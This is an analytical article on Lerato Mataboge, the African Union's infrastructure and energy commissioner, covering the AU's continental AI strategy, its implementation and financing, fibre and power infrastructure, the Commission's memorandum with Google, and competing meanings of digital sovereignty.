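# Lerato Mataboge and the African Union's continental AI agenda

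## Mataboge's office and the AI strategy it must carry out

Lerato Dorothy Mataboge, a South African trade official and diplomat, has been Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy at the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, since March 2025. Each commissioner runs a portfolio in the African Union Commission, the AU's executive secretariat, under a chairperson and a deputy chairperson. Mataboge's portfolio includes digital networks and, with them, artificial intelligence, so her department carries much of the responsibility for the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a framework for developing and governing AI in Africa that ministers endorsed eight months before she took office. Her portfolio is also why she later had a part in the Commission's agreement with Google and a seat on an AI commission convened by the UN's telecommunication agency.

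Mataboge's background is in trade. According to her 2024 campaign document, *My Vision for the Infrastructure and Energy Commission*, she was an economic diplomat in Washington until June 2011 and lobbied there to extend the US law that gives African exporters preferential access to the American market. From 2012 to 2018 she co-chaired South Africa's presidential working group on the North-South Corridor, part of an AU scheme in which heads of state each sponsor a cross-border project. She founded and ran Trade Invest Africa, an initiative for trade and investment between African countries, and by 2024 was a deputy director-general at South Africa's trade department. Her account of her career also includes infrastructure finance and a good deal of trade negotiation, but no technology post. Member states elected her in February 2025, and she took the oath on 13 March.

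The Infrastructure and Energy department is also responsible for digital policy, despite its title. It contains an Information Society Division and organises the meetings of the AU's committee of communication and ICT ministers, which approves digital policy before it goes to the Executive Council, the body of member states' ministers. The AU also classes digital networks as infrastructure. Its list of priority cross-border projects, the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa (PIDA), covers them alongside energy, transport and water. The Commission gave AI to this department rather than to its department for education, science, technology and innovation, which helped draft the strategy.

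### The 2024 vision statement

That arrangement suits the programme Mataboge ran on. She organised it around three "Ds" (diversification, digitisation and decarbonisation), but said far more about energy than about digital matters. She estimated that around 600 million Africans, or 43% of the population, had no electricity, and argued that neither industrialisation nor digitalisation could succeed without stable and affordable power. She wanted annual infrastructure investment to rise from US$77 billion to at least US$150 billion, and proposed a partnership of African states, financiers, contractors and regulators called Africa Inc.

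Mataboge's digital commitments are less detailed. She promised an ICT policy "of the future", a central portal of energy, ICT and infrastructure opportunities, and African leadership through the Digital Transformation Strategy, the AU's plan for 2020 to 2030 for connectivity, digital services and a single African digital market. She also wanted the continent's critical minerals to play a larger role in the world's digital industries. She mentioned artificial intelligence only once, in a list of new technologies that also includes biotechnology, and did not mention the continental AI strategy. She wrote that Africa should become a "credible global rule-maker", which is clearly relevant to AI governance, though she was referring to Africa's overall economic position.

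### What the strategy contains

Mataboge inherited the strategy from Amani Abou-Zeid, her predecessor, who led its preparation with technical support from UNESCO and signed the foreword. The work began in 2019, when the digital ministers' committee asked for a working group on AI. The committee approved a conceptual framework in November 2023. An online session of more than 130 ministers and experts adopted the full text in June 2024, allAfrica (2024) reported, and the Executive Council endorsed it in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

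The summary of the African Union strategy lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within Africa and beyond it, and stimulating investment. "Capabilities" include electricity and broadband as well as data, skills and compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The body of the strategy adds a sixth area, governance and regulation. Under these are fifteen action areas, including public-sector adoption, start-ups, media literacy, technical safety standards and African participation in global AI governance.

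The strategy's leading sectors are agriculture, health and education. The drafters chose agriculture because most of the continent depends on it, and the other two because both the UN's development goals and Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year plan, emphasise them. Next comes adaptation to climate change, where AI is meant to predict droughts, floods and cyclones. The measures are modest compared with the ambitions. For agriculture, they amount to centres of excellence that collect examples of working systems, exchanges of experience between governments, and awareness campaigns.

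The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, after a year of preparation. Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training and the creation of an AI advisory board. A midterm review follows in 2027. Phase 2, which covers the core projects, starts in 2028, when most of Mataboge's four-year term will have passed.

Funding is the strategy's weak point, and its section on mobilising resources contains no figures. The strategy calls for AI development to depend primarily on African governments and companies, so that the resulting capabilities are sovereign, but it also describes the African private sector's financing of AI as insignificant. It proposes a regional fund, a financing strategy and two forums on financing by 2030.

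### Risk, safety and regulation

The strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups. Environmental risks are the electricity that AI systems consume, the fresh water used to cool data centres, and electronic waste. System-level risks include bias and breaches of privacy. Structural risks include job losses, wider gender gaps, infringement of intellectual property and a growing divide between those with access to AI and those without. Risks to African values, the most distinctive group, include the appropriation of indigenous knowledge, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and foreign influence through technology developed elsewhere.

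In this document, safety mostly means security against misuse. A safe system is one that unauthorised people cannot enter and whose operators find and contain any breach. The document takes its list of threats largely from a British government paper: cyberattacks and fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in institutions, and failures in physical systems such as critical infrastructure. It also describes how a military AI system that wrongly predicts a conflict could lead one side to raise its readiness and the other to respond in kind, with both then escalating. It barely discusses the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems, a concern of much AI safety research elsewhere. It mentions existential risk in a recommendation that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on the subject.

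On regulation, the strategy recommends that governments first apply and amend the laws many of them already have on data protection, consumer rights, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property. They should then look for gaps, for instance in the public procurement of AI or the approval of AI for medical use. New rules should be proportionate to risk. The boldest proposal is a regional, independent AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to build novel large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. The board would need the power to refuse applications, but the strategy does not explain where that power would come from.

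### What the Union can require of its members

The AU's continental AI strategy is a policy framework with no penalty for states that do nothing. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, describes its purpose as guiding member states on policy, skills and infrastructure. The strategy leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy, and most of its recommendations to governments are for the AU to "support", "promote" or "encourage" something.

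A treaty would bind the states that ratify it, but the AU's experience with digital treaties is discouraging. The Malabo Convention, on cybersecurity and personal data protection, dates from 2014 but entered into force only in June 2023. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* records participants' complaints about slow ratification, with only 17 countries, under a third of the membership, having joined. Political declarations gain support faster, and by IT-Online's count, 49 member states have endorsed the African AI Declaration.

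Because the strategy is non-binding, the Commission has to rely on softer instruments. It can write model laws and ethical guidelines for governments to adapt, train officials, and publish a readiness index and a dashboard that let states compare themselves. It can also assemble a common African position before a negotiation starts. The legal scholar Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, puts most weight on this last function, and reads the strategy together with the Malabo Convention and the AU's Data Policy Framework as one way for states with little control over infrastructure to influence global rules. That is a plausible account of what the strategy can achieve abroad, but its effect within Africa still depends on what 55 governments choose to do.

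### Who does what

Under the strategy, the Commission must write a five-year implementation plan, commission African-led research on AI's risks, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, find funding, and compile an inventory of the continent's AI research centres. Member states must write national strategies, train and keep specialists, and devise their own regulation.

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has a less definite role. The division of work is clear for PIDA's infrastructure projects. Their coordinator, George Aoko, described the Commission's role as "policy leadership" and the agency's as "technical delivery", according to a PIDA account of a training session in Cotonou. The strategy does not divide AI work as clearly and mostly refers to the Union's implementing agencies as a group. AUDA-NEPAD has some history in the field, having published a report on AI and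 African development in 2021 with the AU's panel on emerging technologies.

The AU handles security questions about AI through a separate channel, its Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflict. The Council has a five-member advisory group on AI, with one member from each AU region and a mandate from 2024 to 2028, according to *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* by the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. Samson Itodo chairs the group. He gave one of the briefings at the Council's ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April 2026, where Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, read the Commission chairperson's statement. Mataboge is not among the speakers named in the Council's *Communiqué* (2026).

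The Council and the strategy's drafters differ somewhat on data. In April the Council favoured industrial policies that support data localisation (rules that keep data within a territory), technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. The strategy's drafters wanted an instrument to guide data transfers across African borders, which a single digital market needs. The positions are compatible if "local" means African rather than national, but the communiqué does not define the term.

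Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, holds the most prominent title. The Assembly, the AU's summit of heads of state and government, designated him Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health in February 2026. His role is political advocacy. The Council "expresses support for his efforts" without describing them, and its communiqué gives him no authority over Mataboge's department. The same summit chose new technologies and the single African air transport market as the AU's joint theme for 2027. Both subjects involve the infrastructure portfolio, so Mataboge will probably have a larger part in the theme than in the Council's work.

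### Implementation up to the Libreville meeting

When the strategy appeared, six of the 55 member states had a stand-alone national AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The continental strategy listed ten others that had taken significant steps towards policies or institutions. Libya has since adopted an ethics charter and a strategy for 2026 to 2030 with 35 initiatives, as reported in June in *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). The number of strategies is a crude measure because a government can publish one and fund none of it.

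Continental progress has been slower than the AU's publicity implied. An AU release that Future Media News (2025) carried in April 2025 described the Union as already supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". A year later, the Peace and Security Council was still pressing the Commission to speed up an African fund for AI and to finish a common African position on AI, peace and democracy. It also told the Commission to "explore" a continental centre of excellence, which suggests nobody had yet decided whether to build one.

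In May 2026 the AU's energy ministers asked for a continental policy framework and model legislation for planning digital and energy infrastructure together, as reported in allAfrica's *African Union Stc-T&e Energy Session Charts Bold Path From Policy to Action*. This too was a request for documents, but Mataboge is well placed to deliver them because her portfolio covers both fields.

The digital ministers' committee met in Libreville, Gabon, in the last week of October 2026. Mataboge's department organised the session with the Gabonese government. Nigerdiaspora's *Union africaine : Libreville accueille la 6e session du Comité technique spécialisé* (2026), based on an AU press notice, lists three AI items on the agenda: a draft action plan for the continental strategy, a financing and investment plan, and guidelines on governance and regulation. The draft action plan may be the implementation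 plan of the 2025 release under another name, or its successor. In either case, ministers were still reviewing the basic instruments of Phase 1 two months before it was due to end.

In her address to the committee, Mataboge presented the six pillars of its work, including AI. *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reports that she told ministers digital infrastructure had become as essential to national development as roads, railways, ports and electricity. She treated connectivity, data governance, cybersecurity and AI as linked parts of one economic transformation, and urged faster investment in cross-border fibre, regional data centres, internet exchange points and cloud infrastructure. She also asked for cooperation on digital identity and cross-border payments as steps towards the single digital market, and said citizens should see the results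 in cheaper connections, jobs and better public services. Channel Africa's shorter report, *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon*, has a similar emphasis and says she linked data governance and local innovation to future economic sovereignty. Apart from cybersecurity, neither report mentions her discussing the risks that take up much of the strategy, but both are brief and she may have said more.

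About fifteen digital ministers from the African Union's 55 member states attended, according to L'Union's *Gabon Digital Week*, though other states may have sent officials. The meeting ended with a Libreville Declaration, but L'Union, a Gabonese daily, did not report its contents. None of L'Union, Romero Rams or Channel Africa recorded whether ministers approved the three AI drafts. Ghana's communication minister, Samuel Nartey George, took over the committee from Lesotho's Nthati Morosi for two years and promised to prioritise acting on its existing commitments, according to *Sam George to Champion Africa’s Digital Transformation* (2026). Gabon, the host, was still finalising its own national AI strategy a month later, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*.

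## What Mataboge says holds African AI back

According to the African Union press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), Mataboge named four obstacles to African AI: digital infrastructure, the AI skills gap, the absence of high-quality datasets and the funding gap. She was speaking on 17 May 2025, two months after taking office, on a panel about AI adoption at a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa. The Commission convened the dialogue with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) during a technology fair, and participants came from more than 40 African countries.

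In the dialogue's closing communiqué, participants declared AI a strategic priority for the continent and promised to work together on infrastructure, datasets, compute and skills, which make up much of this list. The press release gives no budget or deadline. Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, made the most specific proposals on computing. She said Africa has 1% of the world's AI compute and called for regional computing hubs and data centres that run on renewable power.

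### The figures on start-ups and talent

Mataboge acknowledged that African start-ups were using AI in agriculture, health, education and language services, but said that innovation was concentrated in a few countries. She said that Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. She argued that AI should reduce the digital divide rather than deepen it.

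The AU cited no source for the 83%, which probably isn't a figure about AI. Less than three weeks before the dialogue, Cuvellier Giacomelli (2025) reported in *Welcome to the ‘New Normal’* that the same four countries took 83% of the US$460 million raised by all African start-ups that quarter. Financial technology accounted for 46% of the money, energy for 18% and logistics for 10%. Launch Base Africa, a news site that tracks start-up deals, found that only a few AI companies had raised money in the period, including Egypt's Widebot, which builds Arabic language models. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) has since repeated the 83% as a share of AI funding.

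Her broader point still holds after the correction. In Launch Base Africa's *The Five Countries Capturing 90% of Africa's AI Funding*, which draws on more than 350 start-up deals over 14 months, AI investment is if anything more concentrated, but the leading countries are Egypt, South Africa, Nigeria, Morocco and Tunisia, with Kenya absent. For start-ups in general, the concentration has eased. In an update from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026), the original four countries' share fell from 82% to 72% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The fall was largely due to two deals in francophone West Africa, so the share is a poor guide to policy.

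The press release also puts Africa's share of the global AI talent pool at 3%, again without a source and without attributing the number directly to Mataboge. TechCabal's *Africa holds just 1% of global AI talent* (2025) and a report listed by the Social Science Research Council, based on research up to March 2025, both put the share at 1%. The figures may differ because they define AI talent differently, since a count of researchers would be much smaller than a count of everyone with some machine-learning training. Both figures are far below Africa's 18% share of the world's population.

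Mataboge warned that brain drain was depleting this small pool, and urged member states to ensure that future AI specialists were "educated in Africa, and working to solve African problems". Providing that work is harder than providing the education. AI4D (2024), a programme on AI for development, found that weak local demand pushes trained people abroad. It expected demand for AI talent to grow by 50% to 75% by 2030, mostly from private companies, but expected African employers to adopt AI more slowly than those in richer countries. If that is right, improving universities without stronger local demand could increase emigration.

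Many graduates of AI courses also lack the specific skills that employers want, according to *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, a 2024 report by the UN Development Programme and Italy's G7 presidency. Some then leave, which deepens the shortage and discourages investment that would have created jobs for others. It is unclear how many leave. An article by the technology company Cisco, carried by CSRwire, put the number of AI professionals in Africa at only 5,000 and the number of skilled people leaving each year at 70,000, but the second figure covers every profession.

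Specialists who stay often lack the computing power they need. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* suggests that the skills gap is partly an infrastructure gap.

The AU's account of Mataboge's remarks gives no detail on datasets. The problem is easiest to see in language. *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, puts the share of online resources in African languages below 0.1%, against 53% in English. Haddadi told the same dialogue that Africa possesses vast datasets. This can be consistent with a shortage of training data, because hospitals, farms and ministries produce plenty of records, but few are in a form that a developer could use to train a model.

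### The Africa AI Fund and other money

Six weeks before the Addis Ababa dialogue, governments meeting in Kigali had issued a declaration calling for an Africa AI Fund, which looked like an answer to the funding gap. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* reported that the fund would combine public, private and philanthropic capital.

The fund has made little visible progress. In January 2026 News Ghana described it as largely on paper. The declaration contained no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, and did not divide the cost among governments, development banks and private investors. The planned Africa AI Council, which was to oversee the fund, had missed its dates for announcing members. Public debt, an obvious obstacle, averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of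 it. Six months later Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, wrote that the fund had yet to take off.

In February 2026, the African Development Bank and UNDP launched a newer initiative in Nairobi that aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). In October, UNDP (2026) reported that its staff had visited the bank's headquarters to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". A month later, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund, which would anchor a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026). All of these sums are targets, so adding them together would not show how much money is available.

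Mataboge's own remarks on finance concern infrastructure in general. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, she called for African savings to pay for more of it, according to the African Union's press release *AUC Commissioner Mataboge at Davos 2026 Declares Africa the Architect* (2026). African institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, manage over US$1 trillion, according to the release. Much of that is presumably already invested, so the amount available for new cables and power stations in any one year must be far smaller.

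In February she cited the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam as proof that a country can build a very large project with its own resources, and said the rising cost of capital was becoming a major challenge, according to allAfrica's *AU Commissioner Praises GERD As Model of Africa's Self-Financed Infrastructure*. The UN Economic Commission for Africa has since made a similar argument about AI. Semafor's *Africa ‘needs capital’ to reap AI boom* (2026) describes a report in which the commission urged governments to raise more capital at home to adapt to the economic changes AI brings.

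### Fibre and power at Davos

Mataboge's main digital argument at Davos was that Africa has no unified fibre backbone, the high-capacity long-distance cables that link national networks. She told a roundtable on the subject that African countries had improved their national networks, but that without a continental backbone, over 80% of Africa's internet traffic travelled outside the continent. Data bound for a neighbouring country might go to Europe and back. In her view, this raises costs and makes the continent more strategically vulnerable.

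The AU gave no source, year or method for the 80% figure, so it remains unverified. It could refer only to traffic between two African users that detours through Europe, which is the case Mataboge described, or it could also include every African request for a video or web page stored on a server in Europe or America. A better backbone would fix the detours but would do little about the other requests unless companies also stored their content in Africa.

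Routing data through Europe adds delay. Light in fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so if two cities in neighbouring countries are 800 km apart, a round trip on a direct cable takes about 8 milliseconds (1,600 ÷ 200,000 = 0.008 seconds). If the path runs through Europe and is 10,000 km each way, the round trip takes about 100 milliseconds, before any delay in the equipment. A web page or payment that needs ten such exchanges in sequence would take about one second through Europe, compared with 0.08 seconds on the direct cable.

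For AI, cutting the delay is a weaker reason to build a backbone than lowering the price of international capacity or reducing dependence on a few routes out of the continent. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, although it would make a live voice translator worse.

At Davos, the AU put forward the Trans-Saharan Optic Fibre Broadband Project, part of PIDA's second action plan, which links Algeria, Niger, Nigeria and Chad. Niger and Chad are landlocked and have no submarine cables of their own, so a line across the desert would give them routes to the sea in both directions, as well as to each other. The cable is only part of the remedy, because network operators must also agree to exchange traffic locally, usually at an internet exchange point. Mataboge included exchange points in her requests to ministers at Libreville nine months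 after Davos.

She had already made a similar argument about older kinds of infrastructure. In ChinAfrica's *Towards a Connected Continent* (2025), an interview from before she moved to Addis Ababa, she criticised a "colonial model of infrastructure planning" in which transport lines run from a mine or farm to the nearest port, leaving African countries poorly connected to one another. She was talking about rail, roads and shipping, but data follows much the same pattern when it leaves by submarine cable to reach a neighbouring country.

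At Davos, Mataboge also called baseload power, meaning electricity that is available around the clock, an urgent need for industrialisation. She argued for nuclear energy in particular, noting that Africa has about 20% of the world's identified uranium but accounts for 0.6% of nuclear electricity consumption. The AU backed the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Egypt and Ghana as a way to stabilise grids and process more minerals at home. The uranium comparison proves little, since fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power and the main difficulty is paying for the reactor. African Energy Week's *AU Commissioner Mataboge Joins AEW 2026 as Continent Scales Interconnected Energy Infrastructure* (2026), an industry event's announcement, reports her estimate that Africa needs about $200 billion of investment a year to widen access to electricity by 2030. It currently gets about $45 billion.

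### The programme of February 2026

Mataboge gave figures for the whole portfolio at a press briefing in Addis Ababa on 13 February 2026. The African Union's *AU Commissioner Mataboge Briefs Media on Accelerating Delivery of Agenda 2063* (2026) lists 69 PIDA projects worth over US$161 billion, including projects that are not yet funded. The only sector total in the press release is about US$10 billion for water, so the share for fibre is unknown.

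The release also reports a "net advancement rate" of 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, led by digital and water projects, but does not define the term. Six projects out of 69 is 8.7%, so the rate probably means that six more projects moved forward a stage than slipped back. If so, it covers preparation as well as construction, and a project can advance before anything is built.

More than 560 million Africans have no electricity, according to the same briefing, although the share with access rose from 51% in 2017 to about 61% in 2023. Such figures count people who have a supply but show little about how often it fails, which is what data centre operators most want to know.

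The last main figure is that over 60% of Africans are offline. Mobile broadband covers about 85% of the population, so at least 45% of Africans have coverage but don't use the internet. The price of data, the cost of a phone or a lack of skills is more likely to keep them offline than a missing network. A fibre backbone could still help by making data cheaper.

AI appears only once in the press release, in a list of continental policy frameworks that support the single digital market. The Davos release and the African Energy Week announcement do not mention it. Mataboge herself has linked fibre to AI, since she named digital infrastructure as an obstacle to AI in Addis Ababa and treated connectivity and AI as parts of one transformation in Libreville. The link between nuclear power and AI is a reasonable inference from her 2024 campaign argument that digitalisation could not succeed without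 stable power, but in these accounts she justifies baseload power by the needs of industry.

### Whether infrastructure produces AI capacity

In its commentary on the Peace and Security Council's April 2026 meeting, the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) credits the AU with progress on norms but reports a complaint among experts that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. ISS itself believes African control over AI will be hard to sustain without four layers of infrastructure: electricity, computing hardware, buildings and cooling, and connectivity along with the data it carries.

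This argument against regulating first is not fully convincing. Governments regulate imported medicines and foreign banks without owning them, because they control access to their own markets. An African regulator can likewise bar a hospital from using an unsafe foreign diagnostic system. But a government without infrastructure lacks bargaining power and a fallback if a foreign supplier withdraws. ISS is persuasive on that narrower point, and its advice largely supports Mataboge's priorities, since it recommends PIDA as a vehicle for the investment.

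Mataboge puts Africa's installed generating capacity at about 245 gigawatts, which is far more than AI would need, so the electricity problem is different from the one ISS describes. ISS argues that large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, which Africa's power supply cannot reliably meet, but 100 megawatts is 0.04% of installed capacity. Achireko's *Are Africa’s power grids ready for the AI data centre boom?* cites a McKinsey estimate that African demand for data centre capacity will rise from about 0.4 gigawatts to between 1.5 and 2.2 by 2030. Even the upper figure is under 1% of installed capacity. The Grand Inga Dam, which ISS suggests as a first step, would supply 43.2 gigawatts, roughly twenty times that upper figure, so data centres are only a minor reason to build it, though there are other good ones.

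Data centres need dependable power at a particular site. Achireko points out that new lines and substations usually take far longer to approve and build than the data centres they serve, so a country can have spare power and still be unable to deliver it. Capacity is also concentrated in South Africa and North Africa, which by ISS's figures have 65% of the continent's total and less than 20% of its people. Four of the five leading countries for AI investment are in that group (the other is Nigeria), but those four are also relatively rich and would probably attract investors anyway.

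General infrastructure spending therefore helps the use of AI more directly than its development. A village that gains electricity and an affordable connection can use an AI service that runs elsewhere. Munga is right to call power and connectivity preconditions for the industry, but spending on them doesn't add chips. Africa has under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* put the number of graphics processors suitable for AI development at fewer than 1,000 in late 2025. None of the figures in the February briefing measures compute, so the AU could meet every target in it without increasing either number.

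Dedicated computing would cost much less than the wider programme. McKinsey's forecast implies $10 billion to $20 billion of data centre construction by 2030, while Mataboge wants $200 billion a year for electricity. UNDP describes schemes in which donors buy discounted cloud credits from American companies and pass them on to some developers. This is quicker than building data centres, but it leaves the machines and much of the control in foreign hands.

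Mataboge is overseeing the start of the African Single Electricity Market, which is meant to join the continent's regional power pools. It gets less attention than nuclear power, but it is the part of her energy programme most likely to help data centres. Achireko argues that such integration would let one country's surplus electricity supply data centres in another. In the West African pool, only about 8% of electricity currently crosses a border.

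## The agreement with Google and the meaning of digital sovereignty

Four days after her February briefing on infrastructure, Mataboge signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with Google at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa. An MoU is a statement of intended cooperation, usually without binding obligations. Charles Murito, Google's regional director for government affairs in sub-Saharan Africa, signed for the company. In its press release, the African Union (2026) presented the agreement as a way to build "sovereign digital capacity", which is an odd way to describe a partnership with one of the world's largest technology companies.

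The agreement has five priorities: AI, digital and cloud infrastructure; talent and skills; research, education and centres of excellence; start-ups and small businesses; and policy and governance. At the 2025 dialogue, Mataboge listed infrastructure, skills, datasets and funding as obstacles. The agreement's priorities include the first two but not datasets or funding.

Mataboge's remarks, as the AU quoted them, were more modest than its headline and did not include the word "sovereign". She said the AU had committed itself to inclusive digital economies and that its AI strategy gave a clear framework for developing and governing AI ethically. She told the students watching that the signing was "a symbol of partnership" and that its success would depend on them. She had set a more demanding standard at Davos in January, when she invited foreign partners to co-invest. The African Union reported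 her as saying that partnerships must help to industrialise Africa so that it does not remain a perpetual consumer of technology.

### What Google offered and what the MoU requires

Murito announced several offers at the signing. Google aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030. It is giving free access to its AI model Gemini Pro and its research assistant NotebookLM, which now work in Amharic and other local languages. It has also started an AI course for public officials with Apolitical, a company that trains civil servants online.

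The AU described these offers as "aligned with" the partnership, which leaves open whether the MoU obliges Google to provide them. Google had publicised the free tools and the officials' course four days earlier in *Africa's AI Opportunity* (Murito, 2026). The tools were to come through Google's software package for schools and universities, beginning in seven countries. The course was to train 50,000 officials in Ethiopia before expanding with help from the Commission and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Both offers would probably have gone ahead without an MoU, though the Commission can introduce Google to governments the company has not yet reached.

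Neither party appears to have published the MoU. The press release gives no duration or budget, and CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity* (2026) adds no terms. Outsiders cannot be certain whether the MoU binds the Commission or Google, because that depends on its wording. It almost certainly doesn't bind the AU's member states, which run the schools and ministries where people would use the tools.

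Rwanda signed a more definite agreement with Anthropic, another American AI company, at about the same time. According to TechAfrica News' *Rwanda and Anthropic Seal First Africa-Wide Government MOU on Multi-Sector AI Deployment* (2026), it lasts three years and covers education, health and the public sector. Rwanda's government can carry out its side of the deal because it runs those services itself, whereas the Commission has to persuade others to act.

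The press release does not mention how Google will handle data, including where it would store what pupils and officials type, who could read it, and whether Google could use it to train future models. Murito promised "enterprise-grade data protection" for the education tools but did not define the term, which in the software industry usually means that the provider does not train its models on customers' data. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, an analysis from a Kenyan technology site, raises the concern that African classrooms will mostly enrich foreign companies' systems. Whether that happens will depend more on the contracts that education ministries sign than on the MoU.

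Google has since announced more African projects, including an AI lab in Ghana, a connectivity hub in South Africa's Eastern Cape and an innovation centre in Soweto, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Google Unveils Ghana AI Lab, Eastern Cape Connectivity Hub*. The company presented them as its own projects at its cloud summit in Johannesburg in July. There seems to be no public progress report on the MoU, so more than nine months after the signing it is hard to identify any results from it.

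### The talks with Vodacom

In July 2026 Mataboge discussed digital infrastructure and AI with Ayman Essam, chief external affairs officer of the South African mobile operator Vodacom. Vodacom operates in eight African markets and, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI*, shares the AU's aim of connecting every African to the digital economy. The two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement.

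Vodacom has since called for AI rules suited to African social and economic conditions, in a paper published in October with the law firm Bowmans, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group calls for African-centric AI governance to reflect continental realities*. Vodacom would have to follow such rules, so it has a commercial interest in their content. In November it said it would look for partners to build AI data centres in South Africa and Kenya, according to Whitehead (2026), *Vodacom Seeks Partners to Build AI Data Centres in South Africa*. The plan is modelled on a $1 billion venture in Egypt in which Vodafone Egypt, a Vodacom subsidiary, holds about 30%, according to McLeod (2026), *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt*.

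These projects would add computing capacity, but no public evidence links them to Mataboge's meeting. All three countries are also among the four that already attract most of Africa's start-up funding.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or group of states to control the networks, data and computing systems it depends on. The term covers at least four separate matters: where data is stored, whose law governs it, who owns the computing hardware and who controls the models. A government can control one of these without controlling the others. All four would arise if, for example, an Ethiopian ministry started using Gemini to draft letters and summarise files.

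The data's location is the easiest thing to change. Google could store the ministry's files at an African data centre, and the MoU's infrastructure priority may encourage it to build more, although the AU named no site. But even if the files stayed in Africa, the model that processes them could run on another continent.

Moving the files would not put them under Ethiopian law alone. If they were in South Africa, South African law would apply too, and under a 2018 statute American authorities can require an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. The ministry could encrypt its stored files and keep the keys, but the model normally needs unencrypted text to produce a summary. The MoU cannot change these laws. Its governance priority could help officials write better data protection rules and tougher contracts, though Google would then be advising on the regulation of its own business.

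As for hardware, Google would presumably own any machines it installed, unless the unpublished terms are unusual.

Google also controls the model. It trains Gemini, sets the price and decides when to withdraw a version. Free access doesn't change this. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, Fierce Network's *Data embassies are MTN's answer to the digital sovereignty crisis* reported that the United States had recently revoked global access to certain Anthropic models. A foreign ministry that relied on one of them would have had to find a replacement at short notice. Models that anyone can download offer partial protection because users can keep running a copy, but they need hardware to do so. The MoU's research priority could eventually support models made in Africa, which would also need hardware.

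The agreement could therefore change where some data is stored and help governments make better use of their legal powers. It is unlikely to change who owns the hardware or controls the models. Its most likely result is more trained people, who are necessary for sovereignty in all four senses. However, a country can have many trained people and still rent all the technology they use.

### The AU Data Policy Framework

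The AU had already taken a position on location and law in its *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), which the Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. The framework advises governments on how to control data while letting it move between African countries. Under its principle of sovereignty, states should be able to "self-manage their data, take advantage of data flows and govern data appropriately".

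The framework is less consistent when it defines data sovereignty. In one passage, a state should control data generated in or passing through its national internet infrastructure, but in another, data is subject to the law of the country where it resides. If a school in Ghana uses a service hosted in Ireland, Ghana has the claim to the data under the first definition because the data originated there, while Ireland has it under the second. The first definition also gives a claim to every country the data passes through, which is awkward for Africa because so much of its traffic goes through Europe.

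The framework compares three ways to regulate transfers of personal data abroad. In an open regime, such as that of the United States, companies need little prior approval and follow voluntary standards. This is best for digital trade but guarantees no minimum protection. A conditional regime, such as the EU's, lets data leave once safeguards are in place, which protects people better but costs companies more. In a limited regime, as in China and Russia, the government approves transfers and may require local storage. The framework leaves the choice to each state, but it is closest to the conditional model because it emphasises independent data protection authorities and agreed standards.

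The AU Data Policy Framework is sceptical of data localisation. It argues that data security depends on rules and technical measures such as encryption, not on the server's location. Storing all data in one country can make it more vulnerable to attack. Some African countries also lack the data centres to comply, and keeping duplicate copies is expensive for local companies. The framework accepts localisation for specific kinds of data, such as the financial records covered by Nigeria's rules, after an assessment of costs and benefits. Mercy King'ori, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, read the framework as separating sovereignty from localisation, according to IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023).

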